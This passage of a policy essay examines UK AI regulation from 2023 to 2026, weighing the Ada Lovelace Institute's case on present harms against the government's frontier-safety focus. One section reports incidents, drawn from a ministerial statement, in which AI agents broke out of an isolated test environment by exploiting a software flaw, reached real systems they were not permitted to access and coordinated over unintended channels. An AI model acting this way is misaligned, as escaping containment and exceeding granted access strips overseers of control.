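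There was a reasonable case for delay, but it applied mainly to technical requirements on developers. Nobody had settled how to tell which models were dangerous, and the Institute's own research that July ranked mandatory testing before sale as the least workable use of model evaluation. Ministers did not seem to need to learn more about AI before giving the Equality and Human Rights Commission more money, or giving rejected applicants somewhere to complain.

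Birtwistle replied the next day in the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement on the UK's approach to AI regulation (2024). He credited ministers with setting up AISI and the central risk function, but called their approach "all eyes, no hands". The government could now watch for AI risks, he argued, but had not given itself the powers or resources to prevent them or respond effectively afterwards. He said it had done nothing about workplaces, tax and benefits, where no regulator would be accountable for the effects of AI. Passing a law would probably take a year or longer, and he did not want ministers to wait for a "Post Office-style scandal". The Post Office had wrongly prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software.

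Birtwistle added that the £10 million fell well short of the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that the UK allocated to safety in other critical industries. The figures are not fully comparable, because the £10 million came on top of regulators' ordinary budgets and the larger figure covers the annual cost of whole safety systems. The £10 million was still a small sum, since dividing it equally among the 14 regulators would have given each about £700,000.

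Birtwistle also claimed that "only hard rules enshrined in law" would get companies to comply. AWO's analysis suggests that rules are not enough by themselves, because regulators could not reliably enforce the hard rules already in data protection law and the Equality Act. A new Act without new funding would probably have had the same problem.

### Powers to compel access and block releases

By May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's requests had become much firmer. Alongside its critique of model evaluation, the Institute called for AISI and the regulators it worked with to have new powers to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use. It also wanted them to be able to block a model or product that appeared too unsafe, or remove it from the market. It gave the example of voice-cloning systems, which fraudsters were already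 using widely.

AISI would work with industry regulators to test products in the settings where people use them. The Institute put the cost of an established safety system at more than £100 million a year, and thought AI might need more. It suggested that fees or levies on industry could fund this, as they do in medicines and finance.

The Institute thought Britain could impose the access requirements alone, as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, although it preferred to align them with American and European rules. Developers might respond by launching their products elsewhere first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, October 2026) cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain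 had no power to approve models before release, so these figures give little indication of how such a power would affect releases.

Two practical limits seem more serious. No regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded. And in September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. If Britain had had the power to compel access, those companies would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments.

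### The 2025 data Act and the missing AI bill

The Institute's most immediate target in 2023 was the data protection bill. Under Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, organisations could not usually rely on automation alone to make decisions that seriously affected a person. The bill would have allowed many more such decisions, provided the person could contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Ministers found the existing rule confusing, but the Institute thought it reckless to weaken safeguards just as AI use was spreading. The bill lapsed when Sunak called the general election of July 2024.

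Labour won that election, and its replacement for the earlier bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new government dropped the bill's cuts to record-keeping and risk assessment, which the Institute had opposed. But it kept the change that would matter to someone like Ms Smith, the looser rule on automated decisions, which the Institute had also opposed. That rule does not cover decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

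The government has never introduced the AI bill. The King's Speech of 7 November 2023, in which the government announced its planned laws five days after the summit, did not include one. In July 2024 Labour promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" but did not name a bill, according to Bond's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, welcomed the promise in the Institute's statement on the King's Speech (2024), but called rules for advanced models "only the first step". She wanted the law to cover live facial recognition by the police and the use of AI in public services and at work.

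During 2025 the Institute was still preparing for a bill. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that the Institute had set five tests for one, including who would decide what "safe AI" meant and what powers regulators would have to intervene. The Institute thought a draft might appear by April or May 2026 if ministers began consulting in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. In December the Institute's Imogen Parker summed up the aim as "safe before sale", and in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) she argued that this would build public confidence. The Institute had moved from exploring ex ante powers to insisting on checks before release.

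The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill either (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *AI View* (2026), judged that ministers preferred to rely on existing law, supervised trials and narrower reforms. One such reform makes it a crime to possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a general law and a single AI regulator, whereas the Institute's plan relied on existing regulators.

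The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was not persuaded, and said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this was an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

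In October 2026 ministers nevertheless sought some compulsory powers, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith said the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. This comes close to the access powers the Institute requested in May 2024. But the amendment would apply to developers only as suppliers to critical services, such as energy companies and data centres, and not as suppliers to an accountancy firm that uses AI to choose its staff.

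## The case for a frontier focus, and where the two sides part

The October amendment, like the Bletchley agenda three years earlier, dealt with a few severe dangers and left everyday uses of AI to other laws. The case for that choice was stronger in 2023 than the Institute's critique suggests.

### Why ministers kept the summit narrow

The main argument for a frontier focus was that the risks cross borders. A British regulator can order a British bank to correct its lending software, but it can do very little about a model that a company builds in California and a criminal abroad uses to attack a hospital in Leeds. When it announced the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government stressed the signatories' view that the risks are "best addressed through international cooperation". Leaders with only two days together should arguably spend them on problems that none of them can solve at home.

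Everyday harms already had other forums, and the UK government pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted this reasoning, called the summit's scope precise and judged the event a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

The international half of the ministers' argument has held up better than the domestic half. The Council of Europe did produce a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but in December 2026 the ten signatories of Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) were still asking Britain to ratify it. The domestic half, which relied on the white paper's non-binding principles, was weaker from the start.

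A narrow agenda also seemed more likely to win agreement. The UK government, as chair, recorded that many participants thought frontier risks required countries to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with states whose interests differed from their own. China is the obvious example. China and the EU are unlikely to agree about facial recognition in public, but neither wants AI to help terrorists make biological weapons. China did sign the Declaration, but the text also called human rights, fairness and privacy critically important, so some broad wording evidently didn't prevent agreement.

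The Paris summit of February 2025 offers better support for the argument. Its declaration was broader, and both the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that many observers thought the declaration's references to inclusive AI and digital divides had ruled out an American signature under President Trump. Britain gave other reasons, including a lack of "practical clarity" on global governance. The change of president makes this a poor comparison with Bletchley, but the country where most of the leading developers are based did not sign the broader text.

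Ministers could also argue that they were filling the larger gap. In 2023 Britain had tribunals, ombudsmen and an equality regulator, however stretched, but no public body that could check what the most advanced models could do. Summit participants expected "considerably more powerful" models within a year. AISI was a sensible answer, though it relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee later found AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release.

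The Institute had complained that extreme risks were speculative. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answered a similar complaint from the editors of *Nature*. He argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An airline, for example, does not wait for proof that a cracked wing will fail. This seems right, and it means governments should not wait for proof of extreme risks before addressing them. The Institute never quite asked them to wait, however, and the principle does not settle how to divide a budget between a small chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of discrimination.

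In its *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Academy of Medical Sciences joined Britain's other three national academies, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society, in welcoming the summit's progress. The four asked for systems to mitigate both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". One reason they gave for addressing the immediate effects was that people who distrust AI because of present harms may refuse technologies that would benefit them.

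Participants at Bletchley also asked governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Few people on either side wanted to ignore one kind of risk altogether. The two sides differed over where danger comes from, what is lost by focusing on catastrophe, which institutions Britain needs and what the public wants.

### Capability and context

The Institute held that risk depends heavily on how and where people use a system. Events in the summer of 2026 challenged that view somewhat. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents. One agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.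 Others gained access to real systems they were not supposed to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant to give them.

Capability mattered, since the chatbots of 2023 could not have done any of this. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But much of the minister's explanation was about the conditions the agents worked under. All the incidents began in testing or development environments, some of which had deliberately weakened safeguards or faulty configurations. Some agents had been given impossible tasks, and some had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. Narayan thought that standard security measures and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

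The summit's organisers were therefore right that advanced models might escape control, and the Institute was right that much of what happens depends on the setting. But the Institute was mostly thinking of hospitals, banks and benefits offices. These incidents started inside organisations that build or test models, and a regulator that can act only when a product goes on sale would have acted too late. Early notice of large training runs, which the Institute had proposed, would not have contained the agents either.

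A week later, MPs and peers published very different evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They had held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Witnesses described systems whose profiling of prisoners disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Neither harm requires a frontier model, because even aquite poor model can cause it if a manager or prison officer trusts it. The committee also heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, which are a partial exception because better image generators make convincing fakes easier to produce.

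The committee found that people often do not know AI is affecting them. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates their work, and gaps in coverage leave some victims without redress. AWO had reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

Neither body of evidence shows how common the harm is, because the committee collected testimony and Narayan described a handful of incidents in unusual conditions. On the available evidence, context explains most of the discrimination. The agent incidents required both a capable model and careless containment, and the same carelessness will do more damage as models improve.

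### Attention to extreme risk

Davies and Birtwistle had warned that defining safety around extreme risks would draw attention and money away from present harms. The best direct test of the claim about attention is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total.

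They assigned participants to groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

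| Study | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them: up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Seriousness: down 0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after correction; likelihood: no significant change after correction |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change in capability, likelihood or seriousness after correction |

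The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale in both studies that used that scale. They did not reliably make people worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The exception was a fall in perceived seriousness in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so a few results like this would be expected by chance, which is why they corrected for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger Study 3. But only Study 2 had British participants, so nobody has repeated that test in the UK, where the Institute made its argument.

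The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they could not show what years of such coverage would do or how ministers would spend money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly says that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

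The Institute has a stronger case on institutions. According to the technology law society SCL, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in 2024 that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted ministers to pursue AI's opportunities more vigorously and to deal with near-term security and societal risks.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of its original remit, and it had invited grant applications on such subjects. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, nevertheless told Parliament that the new name better described the priorities the team had always had. Hogarth, the institute's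 chair, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms. Kyle answered that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither programme would test the leading models for bias as AISI might have done, though both may be useful.

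The renaming is weaker evidence for the distraction argument than it appears. Kyle's priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and he set up a new team on criminal misuse. He was prioritising crime and national security over discrimination, rather than future harms over present ones. Meyer read the change as part of a British effort to align with the Trump administration. If so, AISI dropped bias from its remit more because of politics than because of fears of extinction.

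Spending has followed the same preference. In September 2026 Narayan reported £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government response to incidents involving AI agents. That is far more than the £10 million for regulators in 2024, though the sums cover different periods. Nothing in the statement suggests a similar investment in redress.

### Institutions for both kinds of risk

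The Institute had argued that governments could build one set of institutions for both kinds of risk. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. It was mainly concerned with frontier AI, after agents had broken out of tests and entered government systems. Its list is therefore a fair test of how much of the Institute's programme someone mainly worried about frontier risks would want.

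| Gap identified by MPs in 2026 | Closest proposal from the Institute, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | None; it gave no threshold for "powerful" models |
| Legal powers of access to models | Access to training data and audits; later, powers to compel it |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Standards and independent assessment |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Notice of large training runs, which covers only part of this |
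| Evidence of safety before release | Ex ante powers over developers |
| Compulsory incident reporting | A national register of AI failures |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to block or withdraw a product |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None |
| Liability and redress | Clearer liability and an AI ombudsman |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

Seven of the ten have at least a partial counterpart, which is a good result for the Institute. Most of the shared items are powers over developers, which a regulator could use against either kind of risk. The human rights committee, like the Institute, wanted to move responsibility towards developers. Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties on developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

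The two sides' proposals do not overlap on containment or the workplace. Rules for keeping an agent inside its test environment will not help Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant, and neither will safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Paying trade unions to take part in regulation, or making somebody responsible for AI in recruitment, would do little to stop an agent escaping. Besides frontier rules, MPs proposed a framework of digital rights and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and warned that no single approach would be enough.

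Shared powers also do not remove the difficulty that some tests need more secrecy than others. The Institute wants affected people to help design and scrutinise tests. That is reasonable for software that awards benefits, but a laboratory checking whether a model can help someone grow a virus has good reason to keep its questions secret. One statute could probably cover both kinds of test, but a single agency with one way of working would find it much harder.

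### What the public wants

Both sides have claimed public support. Kyle told MPs that AISI's narrower focus matched public expectations of such a body, but cited no survey. The Institute has survey data, though it is a party to the dispute and helped to write the questions. In March 2025, it and the Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?*, a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey two years earlier. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

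These answers support the Institute's demand for legal powers, but they are weaker evidence for its priorities. Someone who fears engineered pandemics would also want regulators to be able to stop a dangerous product, and few people oppose such a power when the question mentions no drawback, such as a longer wait for new models. The survey also found that 67 per cent had encountered some AI-related harm at least a few times, most often false information, fraud or deepfakes. That fits the Institute's claim that harm is already widespread. But fraud remains within AISI's remit, and people often cannot see discrimination, so a survey of harms they have noticed will tend to miss it.

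Hoes and Gilardi provide more independent evidence on priorities. Participants in their Study 3 rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, but judged both about equally serious if they happened. The participants were American volunteers from an online panel, so the findings may not apply exactly to Britain. They suggest that people share the Institute's view of which harms are pressing but don't dismiss the dangers the summit focused on.

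### The government's position in December 2026

By the autumn of 2026 ministers sounded readier to legislate. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Parliament's early factory laws had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The Institute had been making the same argument about AI since 2023.

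The measures that day were mostly about security. Ministers would extend two pilots in which AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They would prepare for major incidents involving AI agents and examine how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. They would also look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities, including against AI that evades human oversight. On social harms, Narayan pointed to a ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s, but he announced nothing on hiring or benefits.

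On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. The head of MI6 had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Byrne maintained that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

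Reynolds's worry is serious, given that the White House had interrupted AISI's access only three months earlier. It also justifies caution about one part of the Institute's programme, the conditions on frontier developers. But an American company would have little reason to withhold a model because Britain had funded its equality regulator properly or given rejected job applicants an ombudsman.

Ministers now place most of their hopes in an international agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and then to develop a global code, as Breese reported. The government said in a parliamentary answer that it would give its detailed priorities only after the G20's Miami summit (Collins and Elmore, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Ministers also owed the human rights committee a reply by 14 November, and on 1 December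 the signatories of the Open Rights Group letter complained that none had come.
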